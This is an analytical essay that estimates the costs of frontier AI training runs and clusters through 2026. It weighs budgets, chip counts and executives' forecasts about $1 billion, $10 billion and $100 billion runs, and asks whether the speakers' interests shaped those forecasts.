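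The amount of computing provides a rough check on the $490 million estimate. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. To do that in 246 million GPU-hours, H100s would have to run at 57% of their peak speed in the usual number format, which is high. At 40%, the run would take about 350 million GPU-hours and cost $700 million. xAI may have used a faster format with fewer digits, so this doesn't show that the estimate is too low, but it suggests that it could be off by a few hundred million dollars.

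At $2 per chip-hour, $1 billion would have bought 500 million chip-hours. The 200,000 chips that xAI had by March 2025 could have supplied them in 104 days, so xAI had enough chips for a $1 billion run, but it apparently used only about half that much chip time.

A chip rent of $4.30 an hour would alone put the estimated cost of Grok 4 above $1 billion, but there is little reason to use that rate. xAI owned its chips, and Cottier and colleagues warn that rental prices overstate the cost for developers who own theirs. The rate is inferred from a table of training costs reproduced in Nana Bianca's *Charted*, a page on an Italian co-working company's site. The table gives $170 million for the largest version of Llama 3.1. By Meta's count of chip-hours, all three versions together would cost only $79 million at $2 an hour, so the table implies a rent of at least $4.30.

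### OpenAI's long run of 2024

OpenAI owned few chips in 2024 and paid cloud companies for computing, so the rental price is close to what it really spent. Its most expensive known run that year produced GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks the run probably began in May 2024 and ended in September. The ranges it used for the cluster, the duration and the rent are wide, but their midpoints (on a ratio scale) give:

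63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 an hour ≈ $390 million

That matches the $400 million that AIgazine reports from Epoch AI's chart. Multiplying the three highest values gives nearly $1.2 billion, but all three are unlikely to be right at once. If the three quantities vary independently, and each is as likely to be double its midpoint as half of it, there is an 80% chance that the run cost between $205 million and $750 million, and about a 3% chance that it cost more than $1 billion.

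Epoch AI's list of large models gives a lower figure for GPT-4.5, 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cost about $90 million on H100s at 40% utilisation and $2 an hour. Epoch AI calls that number imprecise, and its method of inferring compute from test scores is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate from the cluster is better evidence because it relies partly on satellite images of the building.

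A December 2024 *Wall Street Journal* article about Orion, OpenAI's project to build GPT-5, points to a similar price. In *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive*, Seetharaman (2024) writes that a six-month run "can cost around half a billion dollars in computing costs alone". The article attributes this figure to public and private estimates of what a run of that length can cost, though people often repeat it as what OpenAI paid. It is still plausible for OpenAI, since half a billion dollars at $2 per GPU-hour would rent about 57,000 H100s for six months, which is well within Epoch AI's range for the cluster.

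Seetharaman also reported that OpenAI had done at least two large runs for Orion and that both fell short of its researchers' hopes. One of them probably produced GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI thinks was an attempt at GPT-5. If each run cost $500 million, OpenAI spent $1 billion on the two combined, but neither run cost $1 billion by itself.

### The other nine-tenths of OpenAI's budget

Epoch AI's estimate of $5 billion for OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 combines two reported amounts. OpenAI expected to spend $3 billion on training, and it recorded $1 billion for research computing as one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the full research cost $2 billion. If the cost was spread over four years, it would be $4 billion, and the total would be $7 billion. Denain and Wu estimate that the final runs for all the released models cost about $500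 million, which is roughly 10% of the $5 billion total or 7% of the $7 billion total.

Most of that $500 million went to GPT-4.5, and the rest went to GPT-4o, the o-series of reasoning models and the video generator Sora. OpenAI spent the remaining $4.5 billion on experiments, basic research, unreleased models and generating training data. All the final runs together seem to have cost $500 million, so it is hard to see how any model released in this period could have needed a $1 billion final run.

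The budget doesn't rule out an expensive run that failed, because Epoch AI groups failed runs with experiments and unreleased models. Amodei said in April 2024 that models costing close to $1 billion were in training. If a company abandoned one, outsiders would see only a larger research budget. GPT-4.5 is unlikely to be one of the models he meant, since its run probably started a month later.

### GPT-5 cost less than its predecessor

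Amodei expected costs to keep rising in 2025, but OpenAI's final training run for GPT-5, its main model that year, cost less than the one for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to a change in how developers divided computing between pre-training, which teaches a model to predict text, and post-training, which then improves how it answers questions and solves problems. Most earlier models used about a hundred times as much computing for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to train models to reason, which made additional post-training far more valuable.

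In a simplified example from Epoch AI, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same performance by spending $20 million and $2 million. OpenAI could therefore put more post-training into a smaller model and still beat GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks. Doing the same with a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have required more experiments and data, and competition was pushing OpenAI to release something soon. Epoch AI doesn't give a cost for GPT-5, but the model's final run presumably cost less than the roughly $390 million for GPT-4.5.

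Developing GPT-5 probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5, even though its final training run took less. The cost of a final run therefore became a worse measure of how much OpenAI spent on making better models. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's R&D compute spending would rise from $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. If final runs still took 9.6% of that spending, 2025's final runs would together have cost about $860 million.

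### Where disclosure ends

The evidence for Anthropic is mostly indirect. The company has said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet each cost a few tens of millions of dollars. It released a larger model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025, and Epoch AI guesses that training it took between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. On H100s at 40% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost $70 million to $280 million. Anthropic also uses chips from companies other than Nvidia, so this figure is only useful for comparing the run with others.

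The largest gap in the data is for Google's models. The table that Nana Bianca reproduces puts the cost of Gemini 1.0 Ultra, from the end of 2023, at $192 million. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, Epoch AI had to infer training compute from test scores and got 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than GPT-4 used. It gives no figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro or 2.5 Pro, or for OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-4.1. Inferring training compute from test scores works badly for reasoning models, because these models also score higher when they use more compute to answer.

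A $1 billion training run for a Gemini model in 2025 wouldn't contradict any of these estimates. It would have needed roughly 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, over thirty times as much as GPT-4. That would be surprising, because Epoch AI found that most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times as much compute as GPT-4. But Google designs its own chips and has many of them, so outsiders can't use cost to rule out such a run.

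Even a company willing to publish its costs would have to decide what to include. Developers sometimes use a large model to generate training data for a smaller one, as Meta did with Behemoth and Maverick. Epoch AI points out that it isn't clear whether the larger model's training should count as part of the smaller one's.

### The verdict under each measure

The development costs in the table are estimated by multiplying the cost of the final run by 1.2 to 4, the range that Cottier and colleagues found for older models. These estimates cover only computing.

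| Measure | Trained by the end of 2024 | Trained by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Final run | No: about $390 million for GPT-4.5 | Probably not: about $490 million for Grok 4 |
| Development cost | Probably, once staff are included: $470 million to $1.6 billion for GPT-4.5's computing | Probably: $590 million to $2 billion for Grok 4's computing |
| Capital cost of the cluster | Yes: about $4 billion for 100,000 H100s | Yes: about $7 billion for xAI's Colossus |

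The middle row is the least certain. At Cottier and colleagues' median multiplier of 2.2, computing for GPT-4.5 would have cost about $860 million. If staff made up 29% of the total, the low end of their range, GPT-4.5 would have cost about $1.2 billion, and even this may be too low, given OpenAI's second large run. OpenAI probably spent $1 billion developing GPT-4.5, most of it by the end of 2024.

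By the cluster measure, the answer is easy but not very informative, since GPT-4's hardware had already come close to $1 billion.

### What a factor of three allows

In November 2024, Amodei gave Fridman a figure of about $1 billion within a factor of three, a range of about $330 million to $3 billion. The central estimates for GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 are near the bottom of this range, as is half a billion dollars for a six-month run. If Grok 3 cost as much per FLOP as Grok 4, it cost about $450 million, which is also within the range. Under the assumptions used above for GPT-4.5, there is about a 63% chance that its run cost at least $330 million.

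Without the factor of three, none of these runs counts as a $1 billion run. People would not ordinarily describe a cost of $490 million as $1 billion.

Amodei's hedged claim is still informative. His range begins almost exactly at $316 million, the halfway point between $100 million and $1 billion in terms of ratios, so he was claiming that costs had gone more than halfway from $100 million to $1 billion. If costs had grown from $100 million in 2023 at the historical rate of 2.4 times a year, they would have reached $240 million in 2024, below his range, and $576 million in 2025, within it. His claim was therefore a real test for 2024 but would have been a weak one for 2025.

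Amodei's own company, Anthropic, may not have spent more than $1 billion on a training run. Even the top of Epoch AI's speculative range for Claude Opus 4 converts to less than $330 million. Anthropic may have been training a more expensive model that it didn't release, or Amodei may have been counting development costs.

Even with the same range, his August 2023 forecast was wrong if it required models to be available to customers in 2024. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 cost less than $80 million at $2 an hour, and the reproduced table gives $107 million for xAI's Grok 2. Epoch AI's highest figure for GPT-4o, 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, comes to about $70 million. The runs for GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 do fall within the range, but both models came out in February 2025. Two companies count as "multiple players", so with a generous reading of "on the order of", his forecast was two months too early.

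### The first run above $1 billion

In 2026, a $1 billion training run was harder to find than companies' spending would suggest. In September 2026, Epoch AI still named Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Poleg's chart of the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database reached only hundreds of millions of dollars in July 2026. Both leave out runs that outsiders can't estimate.

The most specific candidates come from a comment under *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. The commenter argues that Anthropic's Claude Mythos and an OpenAI model code-named Spud are plausibly the first models big enough to make good use of 10²⁷ FLOP, twice Grok 4's total. The argument assumes that a model learns most efficiently from about 120 tokens for each parameter it uses at a time. With 1.2 trillion such parameters, that means 144 trillion tokens:

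6 × 1.2 trillion parameters × 144 trillion tokens ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁷ FLOP

This shows what size of model would suit such a run, but it doesn't show that either company did one. At Grok 4's cost per FLOP, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would cost $980 million. But Epoch AI finds that computing per dollar roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, came to dominate new spending. On those chips, the run might cost about $500 million. So even if the commenter is right about both models, it's possible that neither cost $1 billion.

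Jeetu Patel, the president of Cisco, gave a much higher figure in August 2026. According to 华尔街见闻's *一个闭源AI模型烧掉50亿美元，可能几个月后就过时*, a Chinese financial news item, he said that training a frontier model cost $3 billion to $5 billion and that a company would need $20 billion to $30 billion in revenue to recover that cost. He gave no method and didn't say which costs he was counting, and his company sells networking equipment for data centres. His range would be reasonable for development costs but isn't good evidence about the cost of a final training run.

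Equipment was no longer an obstacle by then. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that the site had computing power equal to 1.1 million H100s in August 2026. At $2 an hour per H100 equivalent, using all of it for 19 days would cost $1 billion. But SpaceXAI, xAI's successor, shares the site with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor, so a single run is unlikely to use all of it.

The best argument that a training run has cost more than $1 billion comes from budgets. OpenAI's $50 billion computing budget for 2026 is roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. If half of the 2026 budget goes to R&D, a smaller share than in 2024, and final training runs take 9.6% of that half, those runs would cost $2.4 billion in total. GPT-4.5 alone took about four-fifths of the money for final runs in 2024, so a single run costing more than $1 billion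 would not be surprising. Even if final runs took only 4% of R&D spending, they would total $1 billion, enough for one run of that size.

The growth in past costs also suggests 2026. If costs rose 3.5 times a year from Grok 4's $490 million in July 2025, they would have reached $1 billion in about February 2026, or in May at 2.4 times a year. A company can depart from such a trend when it finds a cheaper way to improve its models, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, but Epoch AI expected this saving to be temporary and GPT-6 to need more computing than GPT-4.5.

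Company filings don't settle the question. Anthropic's public filing for its stock market listing reports $8.945 billion of compute and infrastructure expense for the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), but that figure covers the whole company rather than a single training run. More likely than not, at least one company had completed a $1 billion final run by December 2026, but no estimate with a published method yet identifies the model.

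## Has $10 billion been reached, and is $100 billion by 2027 still possible?

Almost certainly nobody had completed a $10 billion training run by December 2026, although at least one cluster had cost more than that. A $100 billion run by the end of 2027 would require faster growth than the companies have recently shown, but a $100 billion cluster by then is possible.

These answers are firmer than the one about $1 billion because company budgets are now useful evidence. A training run can't cost more than its owner spent on computing while it lasted. That limit was nearly useless for the $1 billion question, since OpenAI was already spending several times that much in a year. But $10 billion is more than Anthropic spent on computing in all of 2025, and $100 billion is twice what OpenAI planned to spend in 2026.

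### Anthropic's computing bill

Anthropic is the clearest test case because it had to publish its spending before listing on the stock market. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, a November 2026 Epoch AI analysis by Josh You, gives $433 million for 2023 and nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone. *OpenAI抢跑融资、Anthropic账单压顶* (吕, 2026), a Chinese business news article on a draft of the prospectus, gives about $7.3 billion for 2025. Spending grew about seventeenfold from 2023 to 2025. If it grew by the same factor each year, it was about $1.8 billion in 2024.

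| Period | Anthropic's spending on computing | As a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $433 million | $433 million |
| 2024 | about $1.8 billion (interpolated) | about $1.8 billion |
| 2025 | about $7.3 billion | about $7.3 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $8.9 billion | $18 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $9.9 billion | $39 billion |

Anthropic therefore had no $10 billion run in 2025. Even a run that started in 2023 could not have cost that much, because all of Anthropic's computing from 2023 through 2025 probably cost about $9.5 billion.

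The $7.3 billion covers both training models and serving customers. The Information reported $4.1 billion for training alone, which sets a tighter limit on the cost of any single run. Epoch AI treats that figure as R&D compute and infers another $2.7 billion for inference from a reported profit margin. The two add up to $6.8 billion, which is close to the prospectus total of $7.3 billion even though one comes from a press leak and the other from a calculation. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's total expenses for the year, including staff pay, were $9.7 billion, which is still below $10 billion.

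The yearly total for 2026 no longer rules out a $10 billion run. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, puts the total for the first nine months at $18.8 billion, 4.3 times as much as in the same months of 2025. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year will come to about $29 billion.

But a run has to fit into a few months. If Anthropic had finished a 120-day run on 30 September, the run would have covered the third quarter and the last 28 days of the second. Anthropic spent about $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter, and all its computing over the 120 days cost about $11.6 billion. A $10 billion run would have taken 86% of that. Anthropic can't have done such a run and also sold $17 billion worth of services in the third quarter, because those services depend on the same kind of chips.

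### What $10 billion buys

At $2 per H100-hour, $10 billion buys 5 billion chip-hours. Using them up in 120 days takes:

5 billion chip-hours ÷ (120 × 24 hours) ≈ 1.7 million H100s

That is about the size of OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the fleet was equivalent to 1.7 million H100s and drew 1.9 gigawatts. OpenAI could have done a $10 billion training run in four months if it had shut down ChatGPT and stopped all other research.

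The number of chips needed for a $10 billion run depends on their price. At the October 2026 price of $2.74 an hour, 1.3 million H100s would be enough. If newer chips give twice as much computing per dollar, the run would need the equivalent of 3.5 million H100s.

Measuring runs in gigawatts avoids most of this. In Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei put the cost at $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt-year. At that price, using one gigawatt for 120 days costs $3.3 billion to $4.9 billion, so a $10 billion run of that length takes two to three gigawatts.

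No single site is that large. Even Colossus 2, at 1.1 million H100 equivalents, would have to run without interruption for 189 days to use 5 billion chip-hours. Between the start of August and 5 December 2026, it could have done at most $6.7 billion of training at $2 per chip-hour, even with no other users. To reach $10 billion in that time, a company would have had to link several of the world's largest sites and use them almost entirely for that run.

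The supply of chips is a smaller problem than it seems. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which supplies the TPU chips that Google designs, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. At the H100 price, that would be enough for a $10 billion run. But those chips still had to go into buildings with power and then train a model for four months, so they can't have finished one by December.

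### OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google

OpenAI's $50 billion budget for 2026 is about triple its 2025 spending, which implies that it spent about $17 billion in 2025. Its leaked accounts fit that figure. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that OpenAI's costs in 2025 were $34 billion and that close to half went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing. The match is partly coincidence, because OpenAI had other suppliers and may have paid Microsoft for things other than computing.

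A $17 billion budget could cover a $10 billion run, but not if the run lasted only 120 days. If OpenAI's spending was growing threefold a year, all its computing over the last 120 days of 2025 cost less than $8 billion. Epoch AI's estimate of about $9 billion for OpenAI's R&D compute that year also suggests that no run reached $10 billion.

The limit is looser for 2026. At $50 billion a year, all the computing OpenAI uses in 120 days costs about $16 billion, so a $10 billion run would take about 60% of it. If half of OpenAI's computing goes to research and training, as in Amodei's stylised examples, the run would need more than that half, and OpenAI would have to stop its experiments and take chips from paying customers. A company could do this for a few weeks, but it is hard to imagine OpenAI doing it for four months without anyone noticing.

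xAI's chip count is a better guide to its training spending than its accounts. At $2 per chip-hour, running the 230,000 chips it had in July 2025 for a full year would cost about $4 billion. Colossus 2 added more computing power late in the year, but Epoch AI still ranks xAI's successor, SpaceXAI, as probably fifth among the leading developers by computing power at the end of 2025. xAI had no $10 billion training run that year.

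There is reason to doubt that xAI had a $10 billion training run in 2026 either. SpaceX's prospectus disclosed a contract under which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for xAI's computing, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. At $2 an hour per H100, that would rent about 860,000 H100s, or fewer if Anthropic pays a higher rate. So the owner of the largest known cluster has been renting out a large part of its capacity to a competitor. Even if Anthropic used everything it rents there for one 120-day run, that run would cost about $5 billion.

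Meta and Google are harder to judge because their enormous budgets pay for much besides AI models. A $10 billion run would be 1.4% of the nearly $700 billion that the largest cloud companies expected to spend on infrastructure in 2026. Axios points out that some of that money also pays for data centre leases and power contracts for later years. The total is too large to rule out a $10 billion run at either company.

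Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had the equivalent of 1 million to 2.5 million H100s at the end of 2025. A $10 billion run lasting 120 days would have used about 70% of 2.5 million H100s, and 1 million would not have been enough. Epoch AI doubts that Meta's laboratory was the leader in computing that year. Meta's largest known run, for Behemoth, cost about $74 million, so a $10 billion run would have been about 135 times as expensive. Google remains the only company that could have done such a run in 2026 without it showing in its accounts, but there is no sign that it did.

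Nobody has published an estimate near $10 billion for any training run. Even the estimate of $3 billion to $5 billion from Cisco's president is at most half that.

Under the wider measures, however, OpenAI may well have spent $10 billion developing one model and its immediate relatives in 2026, since half of its $50 billion would be $25 billion for R&D. Whether it did depends on how one divides basic research among models, which might be difficult even for OpenAI. Anthropic could also have reached $10 billion, but with less to spare. Roughly 56% of its computing went to R&D in 2025, and the same share of $29 billion would be $16 billion.

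Judging by Stargate's costs, a $10 billion cluster already exists. Stargate's $50 billion per gigawatt works out to about $10 billion for 200 megawatts of new equipment, and Colossus 2 was past that size in January 2026.

A training run would cost $10 billion by about December 2027 if costs grow 3.5 times a year from Grok 4's $490 million, or by about December 2028 at the older rate of 2.4 times a year. OpenAI's budget suggests similar timing. If it triples again in 2027, half goes to R&D, and final training runs keep their 2024 share, those runs would cost about $7 billion in total.

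### Why Amodei doesn't buy more

Amodei expects AI systems as capable as "a country of geniuses in a data center" within a few years, perhaps by 2027, so Patel asked him why Anthropic wasn't buying far more computing power. His answer is the closest Amodei has come to explaining why spending has not followed the progression from $1 billion to $10 billion to $100 billion that people associate with him.

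He said Anthropic could go bankrupt if it ordered enough computing for tenfold revenue growth and growth fell short. Orders run for several years, so $1 trillion of computing a year would have come to $5 trillion over five years. He told Patel that being right about the technology would not be enough, because "if you're off by only a year, you destroy yourselves."

So he aimed for hundreds of billions rather than trillions. This carries some risk of having too few chips if demand surges, and a smaller risk of financial trouble if demand disappoints. He said Anthropic was still buying about as much as the biggest players, and he suspected that some other companies "have not written down the spreadsheet".

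Patel reasonably objected that if such a system was one to three years away, as Amodei said he believed, running it would be worth trillions, and a competitor who bought more computing power would win. Amodei replied that the extra computing power would bring some gain, but the competitor might go bankrupt first. He also said that nobody could manufacture enough chips by mid-2027 to supply the amounts Patel had in mind, at any price.

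Later events partly support each of them. Tenfold growth from the start of 2026 would have taken Anthropic's yearly revenue rate to about $42 billion by the middle of the third quarter, but it reached $68 billion. Amodei had guessed that growth would slow somewhat, so he had ordered too little computing, and the company rented more at short notice. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter, which "currently costs significantly more" than its long-term contracts. That was about half of its computing spending for the quarter, and it helped turn a profit of $974 million into an operating loss of $567 million.

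Ordering too little compute was a cheaper mistake than ordering too much would have been. It cost Anthropic part of one quarter's profit. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that quarterly revenue growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. At 47% a quarter, revenue would reach about 4.7 times its starting level in a year, slightly less than the fivefold growth that Amodei had said would ruin a company that bought for tenfold.

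### A $100 billion run in 2027

The test for 2027 is the same as for 2026, with growth added. Josh You finds that Anthropic's spending on computing has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. The table shows what a run over the last 120 days of 2027 would cost if both rates continued and each company used all its chips for the run, leaving none to serve customers.

| Starting point | Assumption | Everything the company runs, for 120 days |
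|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, $39 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026 | Fourfold yearly growth | about $70 billion |
| OpenAI, $50 billion in 2026 | Threefold yearly growth | about $70 billion |
| OpenAI, about 12 gigawatts at the end of 2027 | $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt-year | $39 billion to $59 billion |

The last row is an independent check. OpenAI expects its capacity to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, and Epoch AI uses 12 gigawatts as an example. All three results are well below $100 billion, and a real training run would use only some of the chips.

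If Anthropic gave one run half of its computing, it would need to be spending about $600 billion a year on computing by autumn 2027 for that run to reach $100 billion in 120 days. Its spending would have to grow 9.5-fold a year from the third quarter of 2026, which is close to the tenfold rate. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of all the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. A $100 billion run would need 20 to 30 gigawatts of power for four months, and Amodei thought the whole industry might build 30 to 40 gigawatts in 2027.

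A run longer than the 120-day limit could cost more, but the company's yearly computing budget would still constrain it. At the same growth rates, Anthropic would spend about $115 billion on computing in all of 2027 and OpenAI about $150 billion. A $100 billion run would take 87% of Anthropic's total or two-thirds of OpenAI's. If R&D gets about half of the total, the run would exceed either company's entire R&D budget.

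OpenAI's plans were more modest than the threefold trend. In February 2026 it aimed to spend roughly $600 billion through 2030. After 2026's $50 billion, that leaves an average of less than $140 billion a year from 2027 through 2030. Spending in 2027 would presumably be below that average. Muppidi's *Anthropic to Outpace OpenAI in Server Efficiency, Internal Projections Show* reported other projections, in which OpenAI would spend about $235 billion to train and run its models through 2028. On those figures, its whole computing budget for 2027 would be under $100 billion. Both plans may be out of date.

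Signed contracts don't change this conclusion. In November 2026, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion of commitments, nearly all for computing, spread over about two decades. About $448 billion of this falls due before the end of 2030 (Rubio-Licht, *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem*, 2026). That averages $105 billion a year, and if payments rise from year to year, 2027 will be below the average. The $895 billion excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated payments (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue*, 2026). Anthropic can also sign more contracts, but data centres take about two years to build, so a contract signed in 2027 will add little computing power for a run that has to finish that year.

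OpenAI or Anthropic might be able to find $100 billion for a training run, but neither could get enough running chips to spend it on within a few months. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in liquidity at the end of September 2026, including an unused credit line. The two companies' combined yearly revenue had reached $105 billion by August, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026).

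Amodei's own account of the industry is also inconsistent with a $100 billion run. In his simplified example, a company spends $100 billion a year on computing, but only half of that goes to training, and that half has to cover every experiment and every model. When Patel suggested that Anthropic itself might be at about $100 billion a year by 2027 or 2028, Amodei said the numbers were too small, but he gave no others.

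He may also want growth to slow. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* refers to his call for developers to coordinate on pacing frontier AI, and the company expects its figures to change if they do. Such an agreement would make a $100 billion run even less likely.

### A $100 billion cluster in 2027

At Stargate's cost of $50 billion per gigawatt, a $100 billion cluster would have a capacity of two gigawatts. No company had a cluster that large in December 2026, but some sites under construction are planned to be nearly that size. If the first phase of Meta's Hyperion passes 1.5 gigawatts by the end of 2027, as SemiAnalysis expected, it will cost at least $75 billion at the same rate.

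Extending the trend for the largest single site gives a similar answer. If its capacity keeps doubling every seven months, as it has recently, it will grow from 1.1 million H100 equivalents at Colossus 2 in August 2026 to about 5.4 million in December 2027. At $40,000 each, these would cost over $200 billion, but newer chips provide the same computing for about half as much, reducing the total to $107 billion. Another generation of cheaper chips would bring it below $100 billion. There is perhaps a 50% chance that a single site will be worth $100 billion by the end of 2027.

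Linked sites should count as one cluster when they can work on the same training run, and counting them that way makes a $100 billion cluster by 2027 more likely. Two gigawatts would be only about a sixth of the capacity OpenAI expects to have in 2027. According to 22V Research (2026), a firm that advises investors, Broadcom has pointed to 5 gigawatts of demand from Anthropic in 2027 and 10 in 2028. But 5 gigawatts of capacity includes a $100 billion cluster only if enough of it shares a fast network, and developers rarely disclose how much does.

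Spending commitments are weaker evidence than buildings. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Investments Add to Fears About Circular AI Deals* (2025) put OpenAI's commitments at $1.4 trillion in November 2025, but Parekh's newsletter comparison *AI* (2026) put them at $750 billion in September 2026. The two figures clearly don't count the same things. Announced gigawatts can also mislead. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion over ten years on up to 5 gigawatts from Amazon. At Amodei's price of $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt-year, $100 billion would pay for at most one gigawatt for ten years. Probably the $100 billion is a minimum and the 5 gigawatts is a maximum that Anthropic may never use.

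Anthropic's purchase commitments are also spread across Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Broadcom and several smaller suppliers, and it has begun planning its own data centres (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Using many suppliers protects the company if one is late, but makes it harder to assemble a single giant cluster. OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI look more likely to have one first.

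If the cluster's last chips come online in December 2027, a 90-day training run on the full cluster, costing about $11 billion, won't finish before March 2028.

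## Did the speakers' interests shape the numbers?

Most of the leaders who predicted rising training costs stood to gain if people believed them. A high price justifies asking investors for more money and may put off smaller rivals. It also supports requests to governments about chips and electricity. All these interests give speakers a reason to forecast high, and most forecasts for final training runs did turn out too high. But there is little sign that anyone gave a number he didn't believe. The speakers' interests more likely affected which numbers they talked about and when.

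### The $1 billion in Anthropic's pitch

In April 2023, four months before Amodei told founders to expect $1 billion models in 2024, TechCrunch obtained documents that Anthropic had prepared for investors. According to AIwire's *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* (2023), Anthropic wanted to raise $5 billion over two years and planned to spend $1 billion over 18 months developing "Claude-next", a model ten times more powerful than existing ones. It told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". This forecast was also a sales argument, because it implied that investors who waited would miss their chance.

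Anthropic had a strong reason to make the project sound large, because it had raised $704 million in its first two funding rounds and was asking for much more. The documents were confidential, so Anthropic can't have meant them to discourage rivals or persuade officials. If any interest led Anthropic to inflate the $1 billion figure, it was the wish to raise money.

But the same documents show that the $1 billion was a budget for much more than a training run. Anthropic estimated that Claude-next would need 10²⁵ FLOP, less than half of what GPT-4 is thought to have used. That much computing would cost about $14 million on H100s at 40% utilisation and $2 an hour, or about $19 million at the cost per FLOP that Cottier and colleagues estimate for GPT-4. The final run would therefore have taken up only 1% to 2% of the budget, and the rest would have gone on experiments, staff, spare capacity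 and other company expenses.

Amodei may also have meant the cost of developing a model when he spoke to the founders that August. By that measure, his $1 billion forecast was close.

The budget in the pitch was not inflated either. If Anthropic's computing bill grew smoothly through 2023 and 2024, the company spent roughly $1.4 billion on computing alone in the 18 months after the pitch.

Amodei also had an incentive to predict high costs for other companies. According to a mid-2025 profile in the newsletter Big Technology, he told prospective investors that Anthropic could build leading models at a tenth of the cost. That offer is more attractive if investors expect other companies to spend more. This could explain why he preferred to talk about what "multiple players" would spend, but it fits less well with the 2023 pitch, in which the expensive model was Anthropic's own.

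### The people in the room

Anjney Midha, who interviewed Amodei for Andreessen Horowitz, had a financial interest in Anthropic. The firm's biography of him, *Anjney Midha*, lists Anthropic among the companies he had backed with his own money. Midha told the audience that when Amodei first asked him for money, about three years earlier, Amodei said he could get by with "like $500". Midha thought he meant $500,000, but Amodei meant $500 million.

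But the audience was founders, who were more useful to Anthropic as customers than as investors. If training a model costs $1 billion, a start-up has to pay to use another company's. Amodei also told them that using models would not get much more expensive, and that he expected them to stay affordable to run for the next three or four years. A company selling access to its models would want founders to believe both the training and the usage predictions, though that doesn't make either false.

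Nicolai Tangen had far more money to invest. The notes to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Dario Amodei CEO of Anthropic* (2024) call his fund the "largest single investor in the world". According to the venture capital podcast 20VC, the fund had $1.55 trillion in assets and owned an average of 1.5% of every listed company. The $100 billion figure Amodei gave Tangen was the highest he ever gave for a model, and equaled about 6% of the fund's assets.

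Amodei's other interviews make it unlikely that he adjusted his figures to his listener, for example by raising them for a rich one. In August 2023 he predicted a hundredfold rise both to Dwarkesh Patel, whose podcast has a general audience, and to the founders at the a16z event. Five months after speaking to Tangen, he repeated the $100 billion figure to Lex Fridman, although by then he was talking about clusters. But public interviews reach investors whoever the host is, so this comparison doesn't rule out an appeal to investors in general.

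Suleyman predicted slower growth at the event where Inflection could have expected to find more investors, the opposite of what we would expect if he were adjusting his figures to sell the company. He told 80,000 Hours to expect a thousandfold increase in three years, which means tenfold growth a year. A month later, at the Economic Club of New York, his main figure was 10,000 times in five years, or about 6.3-fold growth a year.

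### "Totally hopeless"

The clearest attempt to discourage competitors seems to be a remark Altman made in India. He spoke at the Economic Times event there on 7 June 2023 (Mollman, 2023). Rajan Anandan, a former Google vice president for India and South East Asia, asked him where an Indian team should start if it wanted to build a foundation model, a large general-purpose model like OpenAI's.

DailyAI quotes Altman as answering that "it's totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models." He said that they shouldn't try, that it was their job to try anyway, and that he believed both. Many people quoted only the first half. C. P. Gurnani, the head of the Indian technology company Tech Mahindra, replied on Twitter that he accepted the challenge.

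Altman had an obvious interest in saying this, since every team that gave up was one fewer competitor. But he gave no price, so the remark isn't evidence that he exaggerated one. During the same trip, he also encouraged some public spending on AI, saying that "some nationally funded AI effort feels like a good idea" (Phartiyal, 2023, *OpenAI's Sam Altman says governments should back A.I. research*). This is weak evidence of goodwill towards rivals, because he was recommending research to improve services such as health care, and that research needn't produce a competitor to GPT-4.

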